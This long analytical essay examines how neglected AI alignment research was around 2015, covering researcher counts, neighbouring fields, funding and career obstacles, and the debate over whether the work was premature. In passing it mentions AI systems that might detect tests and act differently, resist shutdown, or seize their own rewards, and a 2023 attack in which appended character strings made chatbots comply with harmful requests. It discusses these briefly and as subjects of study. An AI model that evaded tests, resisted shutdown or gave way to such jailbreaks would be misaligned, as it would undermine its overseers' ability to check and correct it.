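| NeurIPS attendance | 8,008 | 15,390 | 26,382 |
| Todd's count as a percentage of attendance | 0.4% | 0.6% | no estimate |
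| McAleese's count as a percentage of attendance | no comparable estimate | 1.8% | 2.4% |

Both series show an increase, though McAleese's 2025 list includes organisations he missed in 2022, which makes growth look faster than it was. But as a percentage of the number of NeurIPS authors, his estimates of technical AI safety researchers fell from 2.9% in 2022 to 2.4% in 2025. The number of authors rose from 9,617 to 25,677 over that period, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*, which draws on the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026). So AI safety's share of AI research probably rose between 2014 and 2022, but there is no clear evidence that it has risen since, even though the number of AI safety researchers has roughly doubled.

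The kind of work has also changed. By 2025 most technical researchers in McAleese's count were running experiments on existing systems, especially language models, to study questions such as how to stop users from getting around a model's safeguards. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners that had been MIRI's speciality, has hardly grown. McAleese lists three active groups with eight full-time equivalents between them, compared with MIRI's seven research fellows at the end of 2016. He no longer includes MIRI because he dates the end of its technical research to 2024.

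## Did the counts leave out relevant computer science?

The estimates of about ten technical alignment researchers at the end of 2015 and twenty at the end of 2016 include only people who said they were working on catastrophic risk from AI. Other computer scientists were studying some of the same problems for other reasons, and nobody counted them. Farquhar's spending totals also exclude them, unless they held an FLI grant.

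Some researchers also had reasons to keep quiet about catastrophe. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, point out that most work relevant to human survival also helps with smaller problems, and that researchers tend to explain it by the smaller problems because they are more concrete. Even MIRI began submitting stripped-down versions of its papers, after reviewers who found the results interesting rejected them more than once because the AI motivation seemed too strange. A count based on stated motives will therefore miss some deliberate alignment research as well as research that only resembled it.

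### The same four headings

The research priorities paper released with FLI's open letter shows how far near-term and long-term work overlapped. Russell and colleagues asked the same four questions about present systems and much more capable ones: whether the system was built correctly (verification), whether it was the right system to build (validity), how to stop outsiders from manipulating it (security), and whether it could be fixed if it was built wrong (control).

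| Heading | Example for present systems | Example for much more capable systems |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Prove that a robot acts correctly given what it knows | Prove that a system stays safe as it repeatedly rewrites itself |
| Validity | Write simple rules for a self-driving car in an emergency | Give a system values that nobody can write out in full |
| Security | Detect intruders and malicious code | Build a "container" for an AI that may itself be the threat |
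| Control | Hand the wheel back to the driver | Build a system that does not avoid being switched off |

Some short-term work applies directly to long-term problems. Software free of whole classes of bugs is a better base for any AI, and guarantees about how learning systems behave should matter in the long term too, according to the paper. But some long-term questions have no real short-term version. A self-driving car does not design its own successor, so its engineers do not face the logical obstacle that Fallenstein and Kumar worked on. Russell and colleagues also found a gap between short-term and long-term work, writing that little had been done on how a concept learned in one setting would carry over to a radically different one.

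### Six neighbouring fields

**Formal verification** is mathematical proof that software meets its specification. Its best-known success was seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers proved that it matched a specification ruling out crashes and unsafe operations. DARPA, the American military's research agency, funded a programme of similar work, and the field was active enough for MIRI to leave it to others. Such a proof can't show that the specification itself is right. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, FLI's longer list of topics, also warns that proofs might be too expensive for the teams closest to building superintelligence.

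**Safe reinforcement learning** covers tasks where a learning system's mistakes can cause damage, such as learning to fly a helicopter. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) divides its methods into two groups. The first group changes what the system maximises. In an example from 1994, one plan earns 311 on average but only 44 at worst, while another always earns 310, not counting a small later reward that is the same for both. An ordinary learner chooses the first plan because its average is higher, but a learner that maximises its worst result chooses the second. The other group of methods changes how the system explores, for instance by letting it ask a teacher for help.

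This is the safe exploration problem from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and the research on teachers also bears on human oversight. But most of the methods assume that the designers' reward is correct, so they would not stop the vacuum cleaner from dumping its dirt. The field was also small. García and Fernández's overview lists 37 works published between 1972 and 2013. Fifteen of them date from 2010 or later, about four a year, well below MIRI's output in 2014. The overview is selective, so the true output was higher. But in 2022, *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Gu, Yang and colleagues, still described the subject as in its early stages.

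**Inverse reinforcement learning**, which bears directly on how to specify a goal, was well over a decade old when Russell's group adapted it for alignment. Russell had proposed it in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000. Some researchers also moved into alignment. Pieter Abbeel, who had taught a helicopter to fly from demonstrations, became one of the first investigators at Russell's centre in Berkeley.

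Research on adversarial examples began in 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify an image. Hendrycks later cited this area as an example of a safety topic well known across machine learning. It matters for alignment because a capable system that has learned its goal from examples may act like an attacker on that goal, seeking out strange situations that the goal scores highly by mistake.

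**Interpretability** research studies how a trained network reaches its answers. In June 2015 Chris Olah and two colleagues at Google published pictures they had made by getting networks to exaggerate what they had learned to recognise. The pictures of dumbbells included arms, probably because the training photographs showed people lifting them. This kind of inspection might one day reveal that an AI has learned the wrong goal before the AI acts on it.

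**Machine ethics** is the study of how a machine should take moral considerations into account. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni warned in 1994 that society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe", and Weld's FLI project returned to the subject two decades later. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen argued in 2008 that a machine may need a quick approximation to an ethical theory if the full version takes too long to compute in an emergency. This work is relevant to value specification, but rules that are adequate for a car may be inadequate for a system that acts freely across many fields. Russell and colleagues gave the example of programming a machine with an entire body of law. Nobody could do it, and the result would be poor anyway, because legislators expect the people who apply the law to have ordinary human values already.

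Only the overview of safe reinforcement learning gives any basis for a count. For the other work, the closest measure is a set of scores by Critch, who had joined MIRI in 2015. In 2020 he rated how neglected ten research areas had been five years earlier. Agent foundations scored 9 out of 10 and interpretability 8. Preference learning, which includes inverse reinforcement learning, and robustness to unfamiliar conditions both scored 5. Critch called the scores "entirely subjective".

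### Was it right to leave them out?

MIRI explained in August 2015 that safety research on present-day systems was "more crowded and more likely to occur regardless of our efforts". Critch later supported this view on commercial grounds, arguing that companies will pay for robustness because they cannot sell products that fail outside the laboratory, and that advertisers have always wanted to learn people's preferences.

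If companies will solve part of the alignment problem for profit, donors have a good reason to fund something else, but a count should still include that work. That part of the problem would then already have people and money, making the problem as a whole less neglected than it looks. Riedel and Deibel's database also leaves out such work, so it measures the research prompted by concern about advanced AI, which is less than the total amount of useful research.

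A better argument for leaving out near-term work is that it does not address the problems specific to systems that can outthink their overseers. Engineers can trust a track test of a car's brakes because brakes can't detect a test and behave differently during it, as such a system might. In *MIRI's Approach*, Soares said that MIRI looked for problems that would remain unsolved "even if the challenge were far simpler", and nobody was likely to solve those by accident while improving a product. Critch and Krueger add that a method that works now but fails on stronger systems could do harm by making people feel safe when they are not.

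Other writers thought the division itself was a mistake. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two camps "presentists" and "futurists" and wanted them to stop spending their energy arguing with each other. Baum (2016) had already written in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that some actions would reduce both near-term and long-term threats, and the 2018 paper calls technical research of this sort "timeless". He thought the more important split was between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who develop it to benefit society.

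Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that the near-term and long-term communities had good reasons to read each other's work. Early research directions and policies could shape later developments, and people working on current problems could use the long-term community's forecasting.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, took the distinction apart. They found that writers used it to mean four different things:

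- how advanced the AI is
- how soon its effects arrive
- how well researchers understand those effects
- how extreme the effects could be

Work on adversarial examples in 2015 studied a fault that anyone could demonstrate in existing systems, but the same fault might matter a great deal in a very powerful one. The counts of alignment researchers sorted people mostly by the size of the disaster they hoped to prevent. Sorting them by technical problem would have put many of them in different categories.

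None of this shows that the counts missed a large contribution to alignment. Baum's only example of timeless technical research is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Several of its authors were worried about advanced AI and would already have been in the counts. Prunkl and Whittlestone, who worked on such topics themselves, thought the split between near and long term had obscured topics that too few people studied, such as the lasting effects of today's algorithms on inequality and privacy. If they were right, these topics were neglected in addition to alignment. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued for cooperation between the near-term and long-term communities and did not try to measure either one.

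### What alignment researchers later used

The methods in use in 2025 and 2026 are better evidence. Preference learning contributed the most to them. In 2017, Christiano, Amodei and their co-authors trained agents from human comparisons. They wrote that they were following the same basic approach as Riad Akrour and colleagues, who had published it several years earlier without any connection to MIRI or FHI. Their new contribution was making it work with deep networks on much harder tasks. Companies have since used versions of the method to train most of the widely used chatbots.

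Critch gave preference learning 1 out of 10 for its help in preventing extinction, because he expected it mainly to let companies release products sooner. Even if he was right about its effects, a central technique of alignment came partly from people whom the counts left out.

Research on adversarial examples led to much of the current work on chatbots' safeguards. In 2023 Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and colleagues applied the same idea to text and found that adding certain strings of characters to a harmful request got several chatbots to comply. Interpretability grew from pictures of what image networks detect into a large branch of alignment research on language models. Olah, who helped make the 2015 pictures, also co-wrote "Concrete Problems", so he belonged to both groups.

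The other three fields contributed less. Some researchers have adapted safe reinforcement learning to language models by setting a limit on harmful answers while the model learns to be helpful. In a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges its own answers against written principles. This shares an aim with machine ethics, but it relies on the model's grasp of ordinary language rather than on formal rules. Formal verification has been far more useful for conventional software than for the behaviour of large models, because nobody has a specification of good behaviour to check the models against.

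The counts included agent foundations, which supplied few of the methods now in use. A count meant to measure progress towards those methods should therefore have included at least three of the neighbouring fields. It is less clear what a count should include if it is meant to measure progress on systems that people cannot reliably judge, because preference learning depends on human judgement, and a safeguard that survives every attack its testers can devise may still fail against a system that is better at devising attacks.

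### Three answers to "how neglected?"

The answer depends heavily on which research counts as relevant. The middle figure in the table below is based on the assumption that between 1% and 5% of the 3,852 people who attended NeurIPS in 2015 worked mainly on the problems it covers, because no source counts these people. The last column shows the percentage by which one more researcher enlarges the field, a measure taken from 80,000 Hours.

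| Boundary | What it includes | People in 2015 | Effect of one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Technical work meant for smarter-than-human AI | About 10 | 10% |
| Middle | Also preference learning, safe exploration, interpretability and adversarial examples, whatever the motive | Perhaps 50 to 200 | 0.5% to 2% |
| Wide | Also formal verification, computer security and machine ethics | Thousands, at a guess | Less than 0.1% |

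Even under the narrow definition, it is not entirely clear which work counts. Critch estimated in 2020 that about half the world's progress in agent foundations happened at MIRI, and named Vincent Conitzer's group at Duke and Joseph Halpern's at Cornell as the other main centres. The priorities paper cites 12 works on the foundations of reasoning and decision-making, the core of MIRI's agenda. Four have authors at MIRI, three are by Halpern and his colleagues, and one, by Eric Horvitz, dates from 1987. Other researchers were therefore studying these questions too, though MIRI was unusual in bringing them together for the sake of alignment.

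The middle boundary is the best one for judging whether the alignment problem was neglected, because it includes the work that proved useful and leaves out most of the work that did not. But using it means counting every hour spent on these subjects as an hour spent on alignment, which is too generous. If only a tenth of the outside work was useful for alignment, the 39 to 193 extra people are equivalent to 4 to 19 full-time researchers, for a total of 14 to 29. On that assumption, the counts were too low, perhaps by more than half, but the field was still tiny compared with the rest of machine learning.

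Under the wide boundary, alignment hardly looks neglected, but most of the thousands of people included were protecting bank accounts or checking aircraft software. Their number is therefore almost no evidence about whether anyone was working on an off switch for AI.

Critch's scores show that the answer also depends on what a person hopes for. He wrote that robustness had never been particularly neglected in the history of automation, yet he gave it 5 out of 10 for 2015, partly because few people had studied it in reinforcement learning. He gave the same score to research on how people and robots interact, an established field. He said it would have scored 4 based on its size alone, but he added a point because he wanted all of AI to move into it.

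## What kept researchers and institutions away?

Alignment had perhaps 14 to 29 full-time researchers in 2015, even counting useful work from neighbouring fields. The introduction to the Future of Life Institute podcast *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (2016) says that many AI researchers worried about short-term consequences but far fewer wanted to think about long-term risks. In May that year, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and ran its Open Philanthropy Project, had written that AI and machine learning, "culturally and institutionally", gave researchers little incentive to engage with the subject.

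Most of the more specific explanations come from MIRI and Open Philanthropy. Both knew the field well, but MIRI was raising money on the claim that nobody else would do the work, and Open Philanthropy was justifying its grants. Hardly anyone asked the researchers who had stayed away. Some of them thought the work was premature, but institutions can keep researchers out of a subject regardless of what those researchers think of it.

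### Winters and taboo

AI has been through several "winters", when the field lost funding and respect because researchers had promised too much. Nate Soares of MIRI argued in August 2015 that AI scientists had learned from this history to make realistic promises and aim for goals a few years away. He saw the turn to machine learning, which had narrower and more immediate aims than older AI research, as part of the evidence. He wrote that the habit had led to steady progress but had also made long-term questions "somewhat toxic" and artificial general intelligence a taboo of sorts. His colleague Rob Bensinger gave much the same explanation. A researcher who asks how to control a machine more capable than people seems to be predicting that someone will build one, and such predictions had embarrassed the field before.

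Neither Soares nor Bensinger offered evidence beyond their own experience, and the taboo did not hold everywhere. A conference series on artificial general intelligence accepted three of MIRI's papers in 2014 and 2015. DeepMind was openly working on general-purpose learning systems when Google bought it. A taboo on grand predictions should have put off people trying to build such systems at least as much as people worried about them. It may have been stronger in universities, where young researchers needed the approval of older colleagues who remembered the last AI winter.

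The taboo was also weakening. Soares saw attitudes starting to shift, and Bensinger wrote that smarter-than-human AI seemed less academically illegitimate than it once had. So the AI winters explain the neglect before 2014 better than the neglect in the two years after.

### Papers and careers

Academic careers depend on publications. In machine learning these are mainly conference papers (Dewey 2017, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*), so conference reviewers have a lot of influence over what young researchers choose to study. The main evidence that alignment was a bad career choice is that MIRI had papers rejected because reviewers found the motivation too strange.

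But MIRI also got around the problem by submitting its results without most of the motivation behind them. A doctoral student could have done the same and never mentioned superintelligence. To the extent that this worked, reviewers' tastes would have done more to hide alignment research than to prevent it.

The evidence is thin. Bensinger did not say how many papers reviewers had rejected, or which ones. MIRI had published seven peer-reviewed papers since early 2014, a respectable number for a team that grew from one researcher to four. In August 2015 it was not submitting four of the seven papers in its technical agenda for peer review, because they were overviews with few new results.

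Inexperience may have been part of the problem. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues. Two of the reasons, repeated in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, were that they did not know how to write machine learning papers and that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

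Soares described a different career problem, one that researchers could not solve by leaving out the motivation. Academics often take an existing theory, such as probability theory, and extend it or find practical approximations. Much less often do they build the foundations for a problem that nobody can solve even in principle. Someone who tries may have nothing to publish for years, and doctoral students and junior professors need publications to advance.

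Researchers also had no obvious place to publish. As late as 2021, AI safety had no independent conference, only workshops and panels at the big AI conferences, according to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021). The field still grew considerably between 2016 and 2021, so the lack of a conference cannot have been a decisive obstacle.

### Company horizons

Soares thought industrial research followed short- and medium-term profits. He pointed out that a decade is a long time in industry, and he did not expect smarter-than-human AI within the next decade. Companies were trying to make practical systems more general, for example through transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned on one task to do another, but the problem of an AI that resists being switched off was not tied to any product.

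This fits ordinary companies better than the laboratories most likely to take up alignment. Transformer, a publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports that in the early 2010s DeepMind gave researchers the freedom to work on alignment and interpretability, and more resources and research time than universities could. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told the publication that there was still room then for research with no commercial use. According to Transformer, the companies began around 2022 to restrict what their staff could publish.

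A focus on short-term profit may help explain why there is no sign of alignment teams at Microsoft, Facebook or Baidu in this period. DeepMind may have had only a few safety researchers at the end of 2016, but impatience for profit was probably not the main reason, since its founders had bargained for an ethics board to deal with risks they thought were decades away.

### Money

A computer science professor usually pays doctoral students out of grants, so a subject without funders will have few students. The most direct testimony comes from a computer science professor interviewed for *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025). He said he might work more on AI safety if he were "a better person", but he called it a "fringe" topic and said he would stop getting funding and could not support as many students. This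 is one person's account, and because the interviews began in 2016, he may have been describing a period slightly after the mid-2010s.

Karnofsky's survey of funders in May 2016 supports the professor's account. Some government funders were interested but seemed heavily constrained. Elon Musk had moved on to OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale. FLI's awards lasted three years at most, shorter than many doctorates, and the money came one year at a time.

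Open Philanthropy had money but found it hard to spend. Karnofsky said he had hesitated to make AI a priority because he saw few grants that were ready to make, and because his organisation was limited more by staff time than by money. It considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers at a time when about 20 people were doing technical alignment work. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 instead, mainly because it doubted the value of MIRI's research.

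The other problems partly caused the shortage of money. Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI grants, said that starting a field involves several chicken-and-egg problems. A field needs professors who can take on students, students who want to work on its research problems, and workshops where they can meet. Funders have little to pay for until some of these exist, but these are unlikely to appear without funding.

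### Problems for a student

A doctoral student needs a question narrow enough to answer in a year or two, and some way of telling whether the answer is right. MIRI deliberately chose problems that did not yet meet these requirements. AI scientists disagreed about which of these problems mattered, and Soares found that the replies he got had little correlation with the problem he described. Karnofsky thought it would be difficult to build a community of researchers without concrete technical challenges to work on.

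*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with turning the concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical research agenda. On this view, the field lacked defined technical problems until "Concrete Problems" set out five in June 2016.

Well-posed problems existed before "Concrete Problems" appeared, but mostly in separate fields and under other names. Researchers had been publishing algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning since 2000, and FLI's priorities paper had set out dozens of questions in January 2015. A month before "Concrete Problems", Karnofsky himself listed several topics, including how to build systems that would not seize control of their own rewards and systems that could detect when their inputs had changed. "Concrete Problems" put several of these problems in one short list, explained how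 they were connected with advanced AI, and suggested experiments.

Dan Hendrycks later wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he would try to win over machine learning researchers with interesting problems and by making safety work prestigious, rather than with philosophical arguments. He also warned that the field would not grow if its members sneered at people whose work was also useful for near-term safety.

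### The company the subject kept

MIRI was not part of mainstream academia, and its staff had very little hands-on experience of machine learning. In explaining its 2016 grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy mentioned unprofessional behaviour by MIRI's staff and wrote that MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways". It believed that this way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. It also thought that others had been reluctant to do technical work on AI risk because they feared being associated with MIRI.

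This criticism is somewhat credible because it came from Open Philanthropy, which was giving MIRI half a million dollars and shared many of its concerns. MIRI's staff read the page before publication. But Open Philanthropy did not name anyone who had stayed away for this reason, or estimate how many had. The field might also have been smaller without MIRI's early writing about alignment.

Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Neither comment is specifically about 2015.

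Sociologists have mostly studied the people inside the field. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jazwinska and colleagues, 2024) describes how overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future merged into one with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. This community sustained itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. According to a summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues also found close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. Outsiders without contacts or a grasp of the jargon would have had a harder time joining.

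*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites critics who say that the field's ties to effective altruism and related movements made its members think alike and excluded outsiders.

These studies are weak evidence about the mid-2010s. Ahmed and colleagues asked how the community maintained itself, not why others had kept away, and much of what they describe comes from a later, much better-funded period. In 2015 the technical field had about ten people, and MIRI said it wanted to recruit specialists from outside the existential risk community. FLI's priorities paper cited MIRI's agenda, but Hinton, Bengio and LeCun still signed the letter it accompanied. Signing a letter takes much less commitment than changing one's research, so some signatories may still have been wary of working on alignment themselves.

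### Who could judge the work?

If few people can tell whether research is good, donors cannot choose between projects and universities cannot decide whom to hire. Bensinger admitted that a field with few researchers had fewer authorities for outsiders to consult. He advised donors who wanted a detailed independent assessment of MIRI to wait, probably for a year or two.

In 2011 Karnofsky declined to recommend a grant to MIRI. Taillandier and colleagues quote him as saying that his own intuitions counted for little because he knew so little about AI, but that few of the people who ought to know more had endorsed MIRI. By 2016 he had concluded that no academic field could claim the relevant expertise. If so, the lack of endorsements was weaker evidence against MIRI than he had thought, because no field had the experts whose endorsement he was looking for.

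Open Philanthropy then tried to get MIRI's work judged anyway. MIRI picked five of its recent papers and results as particularly noteworthy, and outside reviewers read four of them: three finished papers and an unfinished draft. Each had two reviewers except the computer-checked proof by Fallenstein and Kumar, for which Open Philanthropy had trouble finding even one. In all, it commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

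The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, were divided over the draft, and praised the computer-checked proof. MIRI had predicted that, without time for much more discussion, they would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. That may be true of unfamiliar research, but the prediction also lets MIRI discount any bad review.

Computer scientists could judge the quality of MIRI's mathematics, but it was harder to judge whether the mathematics would ever make AI safer. Open Philanthropy concluded that it would not, but called this conclusion particularly tentative. Russell's group had less of this problem because its papers built on methods that machine learning reviewers already knew.

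### When conditions changed

Several of these obstacles became smaller in 2015 and 2016, which gives a rough test of how much each had mattered.

When FLI offered money, about 300 teams applied, which suggests that a lack of funding had been an obstacle, at least for research on the border between near-term and long-term safety. But FLI announced the money in the same month as the Puerto Rico conference and the open letter. Because the subject became fundable and respectable at almost the same time, the applications don't show whether a lack of money or fear for their reputations had held researchers back.

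Many researchers may not have known about the subject. Bensinger wrote in August 2015 that many computer scientists had been aware of it for only a few months. The following spring, Karnofsky and his colleagues asked 35 AI researchers for confidential conversations and held 25, about three quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. Most of the researchers had not thought much about the risks and seemed broadly supportive. A few prominent researchers who were probably sceptical declined to talk, so the sample was more supportive than the field as a whole. A taboo could also have kept people from hearing about the subject, but these conversations suggest that indifference was more common than hostility.

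The National Science Foundation (NSF) provides a test case that involved almost no new money. On 28 August 2015, NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2015) invited proposals for systems that monitor themselves, recognise their own limits and "behave as intended", even after they modify themselves or meet new situations. Russell had argued for such language. Open Philanthropy understood that one of the two programme directors named in the letter had approached Russell partly because of FLI's open letter. So an open letter and a professor, both well respected, could influence a government funder within eight months.

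NSF's letter did not commit any additional money. NSF stated that it was neither a new programme nor a special competition. Proposals had to compete with all the others for the existing Robust Intelligence budget, and NSF could return without review any that did not fit that programme. The letter did not mention AI that surpasses people. It shows that the wording of the problem had been an obstacle that was easy to remove, but it did not relieve the shortage of dedicated money. NSF created a dedicated programme, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, in 2023 in partnership with Open Philanthropy and its sister foundation Good Ventures.

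Machine learning researchers also became interested once people described the problems in machine learning terms. Open Philanthropy invited academics to give talks on alignment at a workshop. Dewey reported that they "quickly jumped on board" with ideas close to their earlier work, and that finding common ground with AI researchers had been easier than expected. This supports the view that the field had lacked suitable problems, but the guests were people whom Open Philanthropy was funding or might fund, which gave them another reason to be enthusiastic. "Concrete Problems" is also ambiguous evidence, because it did more than offer problems that a student could work on. It came from Google and avoided talk of superintelligence, so it also dealt with the taboo and the association with outsiders.

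Comparing different kinds of alignment research helps a little to separate the causes. AI risk became more respectable, and much more money became available. Yet by McAleese's estimates, agent foundations had hardly grown by 2025, while technical safety research as a whole had grown many times over. If the taboo had been the main obstacle, agent foundations should have grown too. Unlike the research that did grow, it offered students few experiments to run, was hard for outsiders to judge, and was still closely associated with MIRI. This makes those three explanations more plausible, but doesn't show which mattered most. A lack of money is harder to rule out than the taboo, because funders could choose between approaches, as Open Philanthropy did in 2016. Researchers may also have stayed away because they thought the mathematics was unlikely to help with real systems, rather than because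 of their institutions.

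## Did AI researchers think the work was premature?

Some researchers stayed away from alignment because they thought it was too early to work on it. Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and was chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, gave the best-known version of this argument in early 2015. He said that people may colonise Mars one day and overpopulation may become a serious problem there, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". In the same remarks, quoted in a forum post called *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" means "unfriendly AI"), he said that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that this was so far off that he didn't know how to work on it productively.

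In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from February 2015, Ng said he saw no realistic path from the systems that he and others were building to such a danger. That December, at a symposium with Yann LeCun of Facebook and Shane Legg of DeepMind, he changed his comparison from overpopulation on Mars to overpopulation on Alpha Centauri, according to the Future of Life Institute. But Fortune (2016) reported that he told a conference in March 2016 that he didn't object to other people starting committees on the subject, though he didn't want to be on one.

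Roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. That month he also took part in "The Myth of AI", a discussion on the website Edge. GiveWell considered the discussion broadly representative of the case against worrying, and found it largely unconvincing. Many of the critics argued against fears of conscious machines driven by negative emotions, but the concern was about machines that faithfully pursue a badly specified goal.

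Stuart Russell replied in the same discussion, in a passage that MIRI quotes, that the main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions. He argued that a system pursuing a goal can sacrifice things the goal leaves out. Suppose a system divides 100 units of water between a farm and a river, and its goal counts only the harvest. If every unit helps the crops, the system gives the farm all 100 and the river runs dry. A more capable system with the same kind of goal could cause much wider harm.

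Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, raised a different objection in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), saying that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". Russell's argument requires a system that acts on the world, but not one that chooses its own goals. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell had argued in 2012 that people might build advanced non-agent tools before advanced agents, and GiveWell still found this plausible in 2015. If he was right, the agents that early research was about might not exist for a long time, and the tools might have changed the problem by then.

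LeCun's position is less clear. He signed FLI's open letter in 2015, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives his estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe as effectively zero. He may have become more confident since 2015 that a catastrophe is unlikely, or he may have signed with nearer-term problems in mind.

### Why start decades early?

Many of those who wanted to start early agreed that smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) puts its arrival later than AI scientists tended to, but argues that research should begin because making such AI safe would take several decades. MIRI's *Why AI Safety?* gives a range of 15 to 150 years for when it might arrive.

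The disagreement was also about how long alignment would take. If AI was 45 years away, researchers could wait 25 years before starting if alignment needed 20 years of work, but they were already late if it needed 50. Nobody had a good estimate, and "several decades" was a guess.

Waiting is also safer if researchers can see advanced AI coming. GiveWell pointed out that chess programs took decades to get from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. If general AI improved as gradually, researchers would have plenty of warning. MIRI expected progress to speed up as AI approached human ability, so that clear signs might come too late. GiveWell thought the speed was highly uncertain, and neither side had much evidence beyond a few examples.

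The second objection was that nobody knew how smarter-than-human AI would work, so research done in 2015 would probably not apply to it. Karnofsky had once given this argument significant weight, but he gave it less by May 2016, when GiveWell's Open Philanthropy Project made AI risk a priority. He had come to think there was at least a 10% chance that AI would transform society within 20 years, and AI that arrived so soon was less likely to be completely unlike existing systems. He had also heard about more technical problems that seemed worth studying however long AI took.

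MIRI's staff thought useful work was possible even if smarter-than-human AI was 50 or 100 years away because, as Soares had said when explaining MIRI's choice of topics, basic theory can apply to many designs. This argument is reasonable for questions as general as why an agent might resist being switched off. It is weaker for a theory of ideal reasoning, because the systems people eventually build may not reason that way, even approximately.

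The sceptics were right that the design was unclear. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked experts which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, and let them choose as many as they liked (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Cognitive science came first with 48%, while artificial neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%. Today's leading systems are neural networks trained on large datasets with fast hardware, but none of the three got a majority. By 2015 the success of deep learning had made neural networks a much better guess.

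### Alarm and regulation

Karnofsky worried that talk of catastrophe would lead to bad regulation. He thought regulating AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful, since it might slow useful systems that posed little risk or drive research underground or abroad. He also thought publicity about the risks had already contributed to inaccurate reporting and could turn researchers who opposed regulation against discussing the risks at all.

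The danger of premature regulation is a better argument against publicity than against research. GiveWell concluded in 2015 that supporting the field was more likely to reduce this danger than increase it, because governments might regulate AI anyway and would do it better if someone had studied the options. It thought technical research was especially unlikely to lead to premature regulation, because other people would see less need for new laws if computer scientists seemed to be taking the risks seriously.

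Etzioni also complained that predictions of doom often ignored the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They compared his complaint to accusing nuclear engineers who study meltdowns of forgetting about cheap electricity. They recalled that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible. But AI researchers had also often been wrong by promising too much, so the story doesn't show which mistake Ng was making, if any.

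### Two disputed polls

In a questionnaire sent to four groups, Müller and Bostrom asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive and whether its effects would be good or bad. They defined the term as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
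|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 35% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 19% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 31% |

About two thirds of the replies came from people at conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted, who were much more pessimistic than the rest. The replies from the 29 highly cited authors are better evidence about mainstream AI, though the sample is small. MIRI's FAQ of September 2016 gives these authors' median date as 2048, but that is the median for the philosophy conference.

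Sceptics may also have refused to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents and got three more answers. All three expected human-level AI earlier than their group's average, but three answers are too few to rule out bias.

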